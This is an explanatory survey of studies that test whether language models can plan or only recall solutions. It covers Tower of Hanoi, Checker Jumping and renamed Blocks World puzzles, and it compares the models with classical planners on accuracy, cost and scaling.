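### What the prompt left for the model to do

Each prompt gave the familiar strategy of moving the smallest disk on every second move. The model only had to use the previous move to tell whether to move the smallest disk next, check which disks were on top of the pegs, and write down the new state.

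The run therefore did not test planning. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish "insight" (finding a strategy) from "execution" (carrying it out), and chose to study only execution.

The result still bears on Apple's experiment, because supplying the method made no clear difference there either. A million correct moves show that a language model can apply a Hanoi rule in very large puzzles when each step gets its own short prompt. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. This makes it less likely that models fail on big puzzles because the puzzles are too complicated to follow, and more likely that they fail because they have to write the whole solution in one long answer. However, the two studies used different models and supplied the method in different forms.

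A few moves were much harder than the rest. Most took three to five votes, but move 10,241 took 18. At that point the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top. In the wrong replies that the researchers print, the model treated disk 14, the first in the list, as the top disk and gave moving disk 13 onto it as the only legal move.

The right answer won that vote. But the formula assumes that the right answer is more common than any wrong one, and voting lowers accuracy when it isn't. If a model gets a particular move right 40 percent of the time and its wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the success rate to 23 percent. Requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2 percent.

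### Steps that voting cannot rescue

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves of this kind in Checker Jumping. They gave several models the best strategy for the puzzle and asked for one move at a time and the resulting board. This strategy was more useful than Apple's pseudocode, which left the model to search, because it described which positions lead to a dead end. Any legal move that avoids those positions is correct.

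Each reply contained a move and a new state, so wrong moves could be told apart from wrong updates of the state. Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made in Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, but in Checker Jumping it usually chose a correct move and then wrote the board down incorrectly.

The typical mistake was a miscount. On the hardest steps, o4-mini left one red checker out of a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, added an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé note that transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. Hanoi disks have different numbers, so the problem doesn't arise there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested it.

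The errors were also spread differently across the steps of the two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each step wrong in at most 8 percent of attempts, and voting can easily correct errors that rare. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, a few steps went wrong more than half the time.

Working in isolated steps makes some errors harder to detect. Suppose the model omits a checker from the board and that wrong board wins the vote. The next prompt contains only that board. Nothing in it shows that a checker is missing, so every later step starts from an impossible position. A model writing one long answer still has the earlier boards in its context and might detect the difference.

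LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, restores some of that context. The program collects several one-step replies and accepts the answer if they all match. If they don't, it prompts the model to write out the next eight steps, starting once from the current state and once from the state before it. It throws away any continuation that contradicts a step already accepted and takes a vote among the rest.

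Starting before a hard step can make a model much more likely to get it right. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two steps earlier. The table shows o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
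| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The improvement is expensive. With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, against 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

GPT-5.2's results with voting are even harder to explain by a steady build-up of slips. It succeeded in 20 percent of runs with 13 checkers of each colour, 100 percent with 14, none with 15 and 96 percent with 16. If every extra move only added another chance of error, the success rate would have fallen as the puzzles got longer. Success depended on whether a puzzle contained one of the few boards that this model consistently got wrong. Other models had trouble with largely different boards, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the puzzle.

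The model can't reliably copy 12 identical letters, a narrow fault that a different notation might remove. The resulting errors are not failures of planning, since the model usually picked the right move, or random slips, since it repeats them.

### Choosing each move in a live puzzle

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) didn't give the models a method. The researchers connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a Tower of Hanoi program with up to eight disks. The model made one move at a time, and the program blocked illegal moves and returned the new state, so the model no longer had to keep track of the disks and an illegal move couldn't end the attempt.

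Both models began to fail with fewer disks this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once. The change should have helped if lost disks and illegal moves had caused the collapse. The models looped back to states they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40 percent of the time.

Occasional slips don't explain the loops. A legal but wrong move in Tower of Hanoi never makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the goal is at most 2^N − 1 moves away from any legal arrangement of N disks. A solver with a sound method and a small error rate would need some extra moves but would still finish.

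Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns adding a few moves each. The pair began to struggle at four disks, well before the single model that worked in batches. In most trials, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Restarting in the middle of a puzzle may require more reasoning than it seems to. One way to find the best next move from an arbitrary arrangement is to start with the largest disk and assign it to the goal peg. If the disk is already there, the next smaller disk is assigned to the same peg. If it isn't, the next smaller disk is assigned to the remaining peg, out of the way. The solver repeats this down to the smallest disk, then moves the smallest disk that is not on its assigned peg. With eight disks, this takes eight decisions before a move. The rule in MAKER's prompts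 avoids these decisions because it needs only the previous move and the top disk on each peg.

The evidence from live puzzles is more limited than the rest. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran ten trials per size. Su's prompts also contained the full history of moves, so they grew with each move, and a model that has just gone through a loop of moves may be more likely to repeat it. Someone would have to repeat the test with only the current state in the prompt to find out whether the loops come from poor planning or from the history.

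### An experiment to separate the explanations

Put side by side, the Hanoi experiments show a pattern.

| Study | Method in the prompt | Moves per call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | with and without | all | collapse from about 7 or 8 disks |
| Raju and Netrapalli | yes | all | smooth decline as the list grows |
| Meyerson and colleagues | yes | one, with voting | 20 disks without an error |
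| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | no | a few | failure from about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues | no | one | failure with fewer disks than in one long answer |

Splitting the task worked only when the prompt contained a method. This suggests both explanations are partly right. Accumulated errors explain why models with a complete method still go wrong in a long list of moves, and why short prompts and voting help. They don't explain why models repeat loops of legal moves or fail an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Weak planning could explain those two failures, but it can't explain why a model fails to follow a rule that leaves nothing to plan.

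The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their models, prompts and use of voting. A cleaner test would give one model thousands of random legal Hanoi arrangements, with 4 to 12 disks, and ask only for the next move. Each arrangement has exactly one shortest route to the full tower on the goal peg, so a program can mark every reply. A memorised list of moves also wouldn't help with random arrangements.

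The experimenter would ask about each arrangement many times, with and without the largest-disk method in the prompt, and then ask the same questions at the end of a long list of correct moves. If planning is the weak point, errors should increase with the number of disks even in a short prompt, and mostly disappear when the prompt includes the method. If noise from a long text is the cause, errors should be rare in short prompts, however many disks there are, and increase after the long list. Repeating the questions would also reveal hard steps like those in Checker Jumping, because the model would keep giving the same wrong answer to the same arrangement.

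## Do models recall Blocks World solutions or work them out?

VAL accepts a valid Blocks World plan whether the model worked it out or remembered it, so even a very high score doesn't show which happened. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, trained a small Gemini model on about 25,500 puzzles with shortest plans from a classical planner. The model then solved 96 percent of new puzzles with three to seven blocks.

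Researchers usually try to tell recall from reasoning by obfuscating the puzzle, which means replacing its meaningful names with misleading or random ones. A solver that uses only the stated rules should do equally well with either set of names, as a classical planner does. If a model does much worse on the renamed version, it was relying partly on the original names.

### One action under three sets of names

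Mystery Blocksworld, part of PlanBench, is the best-known disguised version of Blocks World. It uses misleading English words, and a later version uses random strings. Here is the action of picking up a block in the original and both disguised versions.

| | Plain | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up the block | attack object | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_0 |
| Must be true before | the block is clear | province object | tv30k33pzoulq16w object_0 |
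| | the block is on the table | planet object | af9tse23ljclsqad object_0 |
| | the hand is empty | harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| True afterwards | the hand holds the block | pain object | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0 |

In every version, the action also makes the three earlier conditions false. "Feast" stands for unstacking, "succumb" for putting down and "overcome" for stacking. "Object b craves object c" means that b is on c.

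A solver can work out such a puzzle without thinking of blocks. In one PlanBench example, b craves c at the start, and the goal is for c to crave b. Only "overcome" creates a craving, and to use it on c and b, c must be in pain and b must have province. "Attack" can put c in pain, but it needs c to have province, which c lacks at first. "Feast b from c" gives c province, but it ends harmony, which "attack" also needs. "Succumb b" restores harmony. The plan is therefore feast, succumb, attack, overcome. With the plain names, most people would see at once that b has to come off c before c can go on b.

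The English prompts also differ in how they present the rules. The plain one explains them in ordinary sentences (for example, the hand can hold only one block), while the Mystery one lists the conditions and effects of each action. This might account for part of any difference in scores. Tests that give the model PDDL files avoid the problem because the two files differ only in the names they use.

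### PlanBench and the models before o1

The main Blocks World set in PlanBench, a benchmark from 2022, has 600 puzzles with three to five blocks each. Valmeekam and colleagues designed eight types of task, but only the first two in the table below require a plan from scratch. The scores are now of historical interest, since they are for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT-3.

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
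|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Write a plan with the lowest cost | 33% | 5.8% |
| Judge whether a plan works and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12% |
| Predict the state after a list of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Extend the pattern of an example plan | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 65.3% | 17% |
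| Solve an example again with its goal restated | 58% to 87% | 60.5% to 77.8% |

For the task in the last row, the prompt contains a solved puzzle and then the same puzzle again, for instance with the parts of its goal in a different order, so a model can succeed by copying the example. InstructGPT-3 succeeded in 77.8 percent of those cases but solved only 6.8 percent of puzzles without such help. GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a list of actions less than a third of the time, so it often can't have been keeping track of the blocks.

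GPT-4 did much worse on the disguised versions, solving 26 of the 600 puzzles with misleading words and 12 with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success on the plain puzzles more likely came from matching patterns than from reasoning.

As models grew larger over two years, their scores changed much more on the plain puzzles than on the disguised "Mystery" ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6 percent of the plain puzzles, the best result for a standard model, but only 5 of the 600 Mystery puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8 percent of the plain puzzles and none of the Mystery ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked the answers as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

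The researchers also tried giving GPT-4 a key. The prompt explained that "harmony" means an empty hand, that "attack" means picking up a block, and so on, and suggested translating the puzzle into blocks and the answer back again. GPT-4 was good at translation and could solve about a third of the plain puzzles, so with the key it should have come close to that, but it solved only 10 percent. Unfamiliar words therefore can't have been the whole difficulty. GPT-4 seems to have been unable to combine translation and planning, though it could do each separately at least some of the time.

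### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

The same researchers tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini within about a week of their release. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller study by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), added the o1-mini result for random strings. Fast Downward, the classical planner they used for comparison, solved every puzzle.

| | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
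| o1-preview, solved | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| o1-mini, solved | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview, average time | 40 seconds | 83 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Fast Downward, average time | 0.27 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0.27 seconds |

(The fuller study puts Fast Downward's time at 0.12 seconds.)

This was the first real progress on the disguised puzzles. A model could not solve 224 puzzles written in random strings by matching familiar phrases. The researchers made up these strings in case the Mystery wording had entered training data since 2022. They also changed the prompt format, so the drop from 52.8 percent with the Mystery wording to 37.3 percent with the random strings could have more than one cause.

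Performance also dropped in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. There, o1-preview solved 94 percent of 200 plain tasks and 52 percent of renamed ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview on 110 longer plain puzzles, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. It solved 23.6 percent, mostly those that took fewer than 28 steps. Every word had its ordinary meaning, so the names can't explain the failures. The model's 97.8 percent score on small puzzles did not predict its performance on slightly larger ones well.

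They also gave o1-preview 100 small puzzles with an added condition that made the goal impossible. It recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. With random names it recognised only 16 percent, and it declared 11.5 percent of the solvable puzzles impossible. In one case it defended a plan by arguing that block a was "on" block c because a was on b and b was on c. The rules define "on" as direct contact, so the everyday meaning of the word misled the model, which shows that plain names can hurt as well as help.

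The o1 experiments cost $1,897.55 in under a week. One hundred puzzles cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o, a standard model. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost, took less than a hundredth of the time, and guarantees that its plans are correct.

### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of language models with classical planners, and they revised it in 2026. Their 360 new tasks follow the difficulty settings of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The longest Blocks World plan from LAMA, a classical planner, had 1,194 steps.

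Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The planners, LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings.

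| | All 360, plain | All 360, renamed | 45 Blocks World tasks, plain | 45 Blocks World tasks, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
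| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Renaming hurt each new generation of models less. GPT-4.1 lost all of its solved tasks, DeepSeek-R1 about 41 percent, GPT-5 about 26 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro under 6 percent. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, three fewer than the best planner.

Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocks World tasks with random names than with plain ones. The random names are unlikely to have helped, so this gives a rough idea of how much the counts vary by chance. A loss of 14 tasks out of 245 is not much larger than that variation, but GPT-5's loss of 53 clearly is.

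The narrow lead over the planners also depends on the choice of domains. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the domain behind the random names.

| Domain | What the solver has to do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Floortile | paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
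| Sokoban | push boxes to marked places | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
| Childsnack | serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |

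Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. It solved 31 fewer in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. With more domains like Rovers, the planner would have solved more tasks overall than Gemini.

Beating the planners at Blocks World is a limited achievement, because they are general programs with no built-in information about blocks, and the puzzle can always be solved by taking every stack apart and then building the required ones. Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini's working text that it often used this simple method. When a model that has learned the method fails on a large task, it has probably made a mistake somewhere in a very long list of actions.

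The planners also need far fewer computing resources. They ran on one processor core and typically finished the tasks they could solve within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

### The four domains that the model recognised

Replacing every name in a puzzle with a random string does not always stop a model from recognizing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified such tasks as Blocks World or Sokoban in its working text, which Google lets researchers see. It must have inferred this from the structure of the tasks. Blocks World, for example, has four actions in two pairs that undo each other, and one condition that every action switches on or off (the empty hand). A model that recognizes the puzzle can use anything it learned about it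 in training.

Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. After the renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognised group.

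This is the best evidence in the study that the model can plan from rules alone, though it has some weak points. Childsnack and Spanner supply 84 of the 134 tasks, and their plans are repetitive, so they are easier once the model has understood one round. The groups contain different domains, so their scores aren't a controlled comparison. A model might also use a resemblance that it never writes down. But the other tasks, 35 from Miconic and 15 from Rovers, would be hard to explain by recall.

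To recognize that a set of random strings describes Blocks World, a model has to compare conditions and effects, much as a person would. Because the tasks were new, the model could then recall only a method, which it still had to apply to each new arrangement of blocks. Solving the tasks this way would involve both recall and reasoning.

### Which replacement words do the damage

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with openly available weights, on 300 four-block puzzles, each rewritten with 15 different sets of uninformative names. QwQ solved 96 percent of the puzzles with their familiar names, but its success on the renamed versions ranged from 5 to 47 percent depending on the words. If losing the familiar names were the only problem, every set of uninformative names should have hurt about equally.

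The model did worst when the words made sense together, for instance when they all came from gardening or court proceedings, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "plant" and "harvest". It did better with unconnected words. Misleading meanings seem to be harder to ignore when they fit together.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, a 2026 study of 35 games, supports the same conclusion. Models had to work out how a game's state changes over several moves. Replacing names with unrelated dictionary words hurt the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B more than replacing them with random strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no statistically significant drop with random strings.

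The pattern has exceptions, since o1-preview did better with Mystery words than with random strings. Familiarity with a particular disguise may affect performance. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw QwQ identify the puzzle as Blocks World only in the random-string version, where it used about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. They suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

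In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocks World puzzles and renamed a growing share of the terms that describe a state, such as "on" and "clear". The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model, fell from 67.5 percent with no terms renamed to 40 percent with all of them renamed. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the puzzles had not become structurally harder. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed or illegal actions.

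### Inside a model as it learns the new names

Scores give only indirect evidence of how a model solves a renamed puzzle, so Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the internal representations of QwQ-32B. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers that depends on the preceding text. The researchers collected these lists wherever QwQ wrote the substitute word for an action, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and compared them across the renamed versions of the puzzle.

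As QwQ's working text grew, the numbers representing "attack" in the model became more similar to those for the words that meant picking up in other renamed versions of the puzzle. The similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, and the numbers stayed less similar to those for other actions. At about the same point, QwQ usually moved from examining single actions to combining them in sequences. It had apparently formed a notion of "picking up" that no longer depended on the word used for it.

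To test whether the model uses this similarity, the researchers took the numbers from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in attempts at other puzzles. Accuracy rose from about 33 percent to as much as 43 percent when the model received early on what it would otherwise have had to work out.

QwQ's base model, without the reasoning training, adapted in a similar way when it processed the same working texts. This may explain the jump in performance from standard models to o1. Standard models may already have been able to learn new meanings from context but written too little before answering to benefit from it. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and four-block puzzles, so it is unclear how far it extends to models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

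### People and disguised versions of Tower of Hanoi

People can reason, yet their results also depend on how a puzzle is presented. In the 1970s the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon began to study problems that have the same structure as Tower of Hanoi with three disks but tell a different story. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes two of these problems, in which three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes.

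| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | a globe | a monster |
| A peg | a monster | a size that a globe can have |
| Moving a disk | passing a globe to another monster | changing the size of a monster's globe |
| Only the top disk can move | of two globes that a monster holds, only the larger can move | of two globes of equal size, only the larger monster's can change |
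| No disk on a smaller one | no globe to a monster with a larger one | no globe to the size of a larger monster's globe |

Every legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others, and the shortest solution is the same length in each. Yet people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

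They attribute this to the load on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in Monster Change, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with another monster's globe. With real disks, the solver can check a move by looking. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished quickly, at about the same speed in every version.

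Later experiments fit this account. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved Monster Change in half the time when they could manipulate the globes directly instead of using pencil and paper. In *What's the Problem?*, people did as well on a version about exchanging clothes as on the standard puzzle, but worse on one about an unfamiliar tea ceremony, especially when they had to keep more in memory.

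The parallel with language models is loose. The human figures are solution times, while the model scores count correct answers. The monster stories also change more than the names. In Monster Change the thing that moves is a size, which is closer to rewriting Blocks World as a graph than to replacing "pick up" with "attack". Still, renaming also makes models take longer. On the original Mystery version, QwQ wrote about 16,200 tokens, compared with 3,600 on a plain puzzle, and o1-preview took more than twice as long.

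### What a drop under renaming proves

A drop in score after the words are renamed shows that the model was using their meaning. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, taking the near-zero scores of standard models on Mystery Blocks World as a sign that these models retrieve answers and don't reason. This is plausible for those models, because they solved almost none of the renamed problems and even a key to the words barely helped.

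If a model keeps half or more of its score when the familiar names are replaced, the lost points don't show that it was recalling solutions. Names like "pick up" and "table" carry correct information about the puzzle, for instance that a hand can't pick up a block it is already holding. Using that information is sensible, and people do it too. Without it, a model has to derive the same facts from the rules, which takes more text and gives it more chances to make mistakes.

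Models may have lost some of these points because they ran out of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026), which puts a language model inside a search program, found that misleading words made Qwen3-32B's reasoning so much longer that it needed a higher token limit to do well. In the same setting, another model matched Fast Downward on puzzles with random names, where models that wrote their plans directly had scored zero in earlier work.

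A score that doesn't drop when the names change can also be misleading. In the study of 35 games, Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same with every set of names because it was already poor at the task. A model may also show no drop because it recognises the puzzle behind the names or has been trained on renamed puzzles.

The number of renamed tasks a model solves is therefore more informative than how far its score drops, provided that the tasks are new and the model doesn't recognise the domain. By that measure, standard models up to 2024 could hardly plan from rules. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 of 180 tasks in the domains it did not recognise, which is strong evidence that it worked many of them out.

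## Does making puzzles larger or harder keep them useful?

When a model solves nearly every puzzle in a test, the obvious remedy is to add disks or blocks. This worked for a while in Blocks World. In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's small puzzles but less than a quarter of a set with up to 20 blocks, which left room for better models to stand out. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve three-quarters of a set with up to 477 blocks. Whether it is worth adding even more depends on whether the extra blocks make the answer longer, the choices harder, or both.

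### Longer lists and harder choices

An extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves but leaves each choice as simple as before. In Blocks World, the effect of an extra block depends on the scoring. If the test accepts any valid plan, a simple routine still works and needs at most two more moves. But finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, as Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (1992).

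NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size N, such as N^2 or N^3. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give quick methods for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. With known methods, the time needed for the worst cases grows so fast that a moderately larger puzzle can take too long to solve.

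Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty of finding a shortest plan to situations they called deadlocks. If block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C, each block is in the other's way. One of them has to go to the table first, so the shortest plan takes three moves instead of two. Either block will do in this example, but in a larger puzzle one block may be part of many deadlocks, and moving it to the table breaks all of them at once. A shortest plan makes as few of these extra moves as possible, and the hard part is choosing which blocks to move to the table. Without deadlocks, a simple strategy finds a shortest plan, even when the parts of the goal interfere with each other, as in Sussman's three-block problem.

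NP-hardness describes the hardest puzzles of each size, and typical ones can be much easier. Slaney and Thiébaux's program found shortest plans for random puzzles with up to about 150 blocks.

Solution length is an even poorer guide to difficulty across different kinds of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues therefore compare sizes only within one kind of puzzle, but even then, increasing N can change more than the number of moves. In River Crossing, the boat holds three people instead of two once the group grows from three pairs to four.

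*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, such as Sudoku and puzzles in which the solver shades cells or draws a loop on a grid. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9 percent of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, while the kind of puzzle explained 24 percent. The best single predictor, at about 39 percent, was how far a common file-compression program could shrink the list of moves. Waugh's explanation is that a repetitive solution lets a model continue a pattern, while an irregular one requires a new decision at each step. Tower of Hanoi was not in the benchmark, but its solution is extremely repetitive, since a program of a few lines can generate it at any length.

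### Google DeepMind's larger Blocks World puzzles

In a study published in April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind made Blocks World larger in four ways. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the PDDL files and one solved example, then checked its plans with VAL. The goal in each puzzle involved only some of the blocks, and the model only had to move the others out of the way.

The "High Towers" series always had 12 towers and one goal block, while the height of the towers rose from about 8 blocks to about 1,000. "Harvest" kept the towers between 5 and 8 blocks high, with one goal block in each, and increased their number from 4 to 207. "Interleaved Harvest" put two goal blocks in each tower and used 2 to 100 towers. The "Grand Challenge" increased the height of the towers, their number and the number of goal blocks together.

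Except in Interleaved Harvest, no tower held more than one goal block, which gives a formula for the minimum number of steps:

minimum = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

The smallest Grand Challenge puzzle has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are above block 3 and three are above block 16. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the minimum is 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. The prompt lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to work out each tower from statements such as "b34 is on b3" that may be far apart in the text.

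| Series | Puzzles | Gemini, valid plans | Gemini, shortest plans | LAMA, valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini solved a Harvest series puzzle with 104 goal blocks in 766 steps, the minimum possible. But it failed with 89 and 99 goal blocks, so the success at 104 doesn't show that it can reliably solve puzzles of that size. Some of its plans for the largest puzzles were far too short. With 207 goal blocks, it returned a 16-step plan when the minimum was 1,614.

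Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini's successful Harvest plans were always the shortest possible, but their detailed results include five longer ones, the worst with 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. They also put the success rate at about 58 percent for both Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, but the counts, 14 of 43 and 18 of 50, work out to 33 and 36 percent.

Gemini's shortest plans are less surprising than NP-hardness might suggest, because no deadlock can arise with at most one goal block per tower. The solver can clear each goal block and then stack the goal blocks in order, without moving any block twice. This restriction makes it easy both to calculate the minimum number of moves and to find a shortest plan. Larger puzzles give the model more scattered facts to look up and a longer plan to write. Gemini's working text fits this description. In successful attempts, it used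 about 47 tokens per step of the shortest plan, whether the puzzle was small or large, and its summaries list the blocks above each goal block one after another.

Interleaved Harvest is the most informative series because the order of work matters. The goal tower takes blocks from the source towers in turn, so the solver can't finish with one tower before starting the next. Gemini produced valid plans at nearly the same rate as in ordinary Harvest, but only 5 of its 18 valid plans were as short as possible, compared with 9 of 14 in ordinary Harvest. Most of the others were 20 to 35 percent longer than necessary. With 8 and 10 towers, the classical planner LAMA found shortest plans of 84 and 106 steps, while Gemini's plans took 110 and 132.

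The comparison otherwise favors the language models, because the classical planners had only 60 seconds per puzzle. LAMA had 30 minutes in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues and found Blocks World plans of more than 1,000 steps. The other planner, an A* search that guarantees shortest plans, failed on almost every puzzle. Gemini's 766-step plan took roughly 36,000 tokens of working text, at 47 tokens per step, and almost certainly took more than a minute to write. A short program written for this kind of puzzle could produce the shortest plan immediately.

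Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote three of the series as puzzles about a graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows. The table became a root node, the hand became a "transfer node" that can hold one other node, and a block lying on another became an arrow between two nodes. This disguises the puzzle better than new names do, because nothing in the prompt suggests stacks or gravity. Gemini solved about as many puzzles in this form, with 14 in High Towers, 13 in Harvest and 14 in the Grand Challenge.

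Gemini's pattern of successes was quite different in the two versions, though. In the ordinary version of the Grand Challenge, Gemini solved the 15 smallest puzzles and only one of the remaining 18. In the graph version, it failed the smallest, which takes 22 steps, and solved the largest, which takes 1,284. If success doesn't fall steadily with size, the size at which a model appears to start failing will depend on which puzzles are in the test.

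### Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban in 2026

Several studies published in 2026 used Tower of Hanoi again, mostly with models from 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, each at several size levels. All six models solved Tower of Hanoi at the two lowest levels. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded, while GPT-5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus failed.

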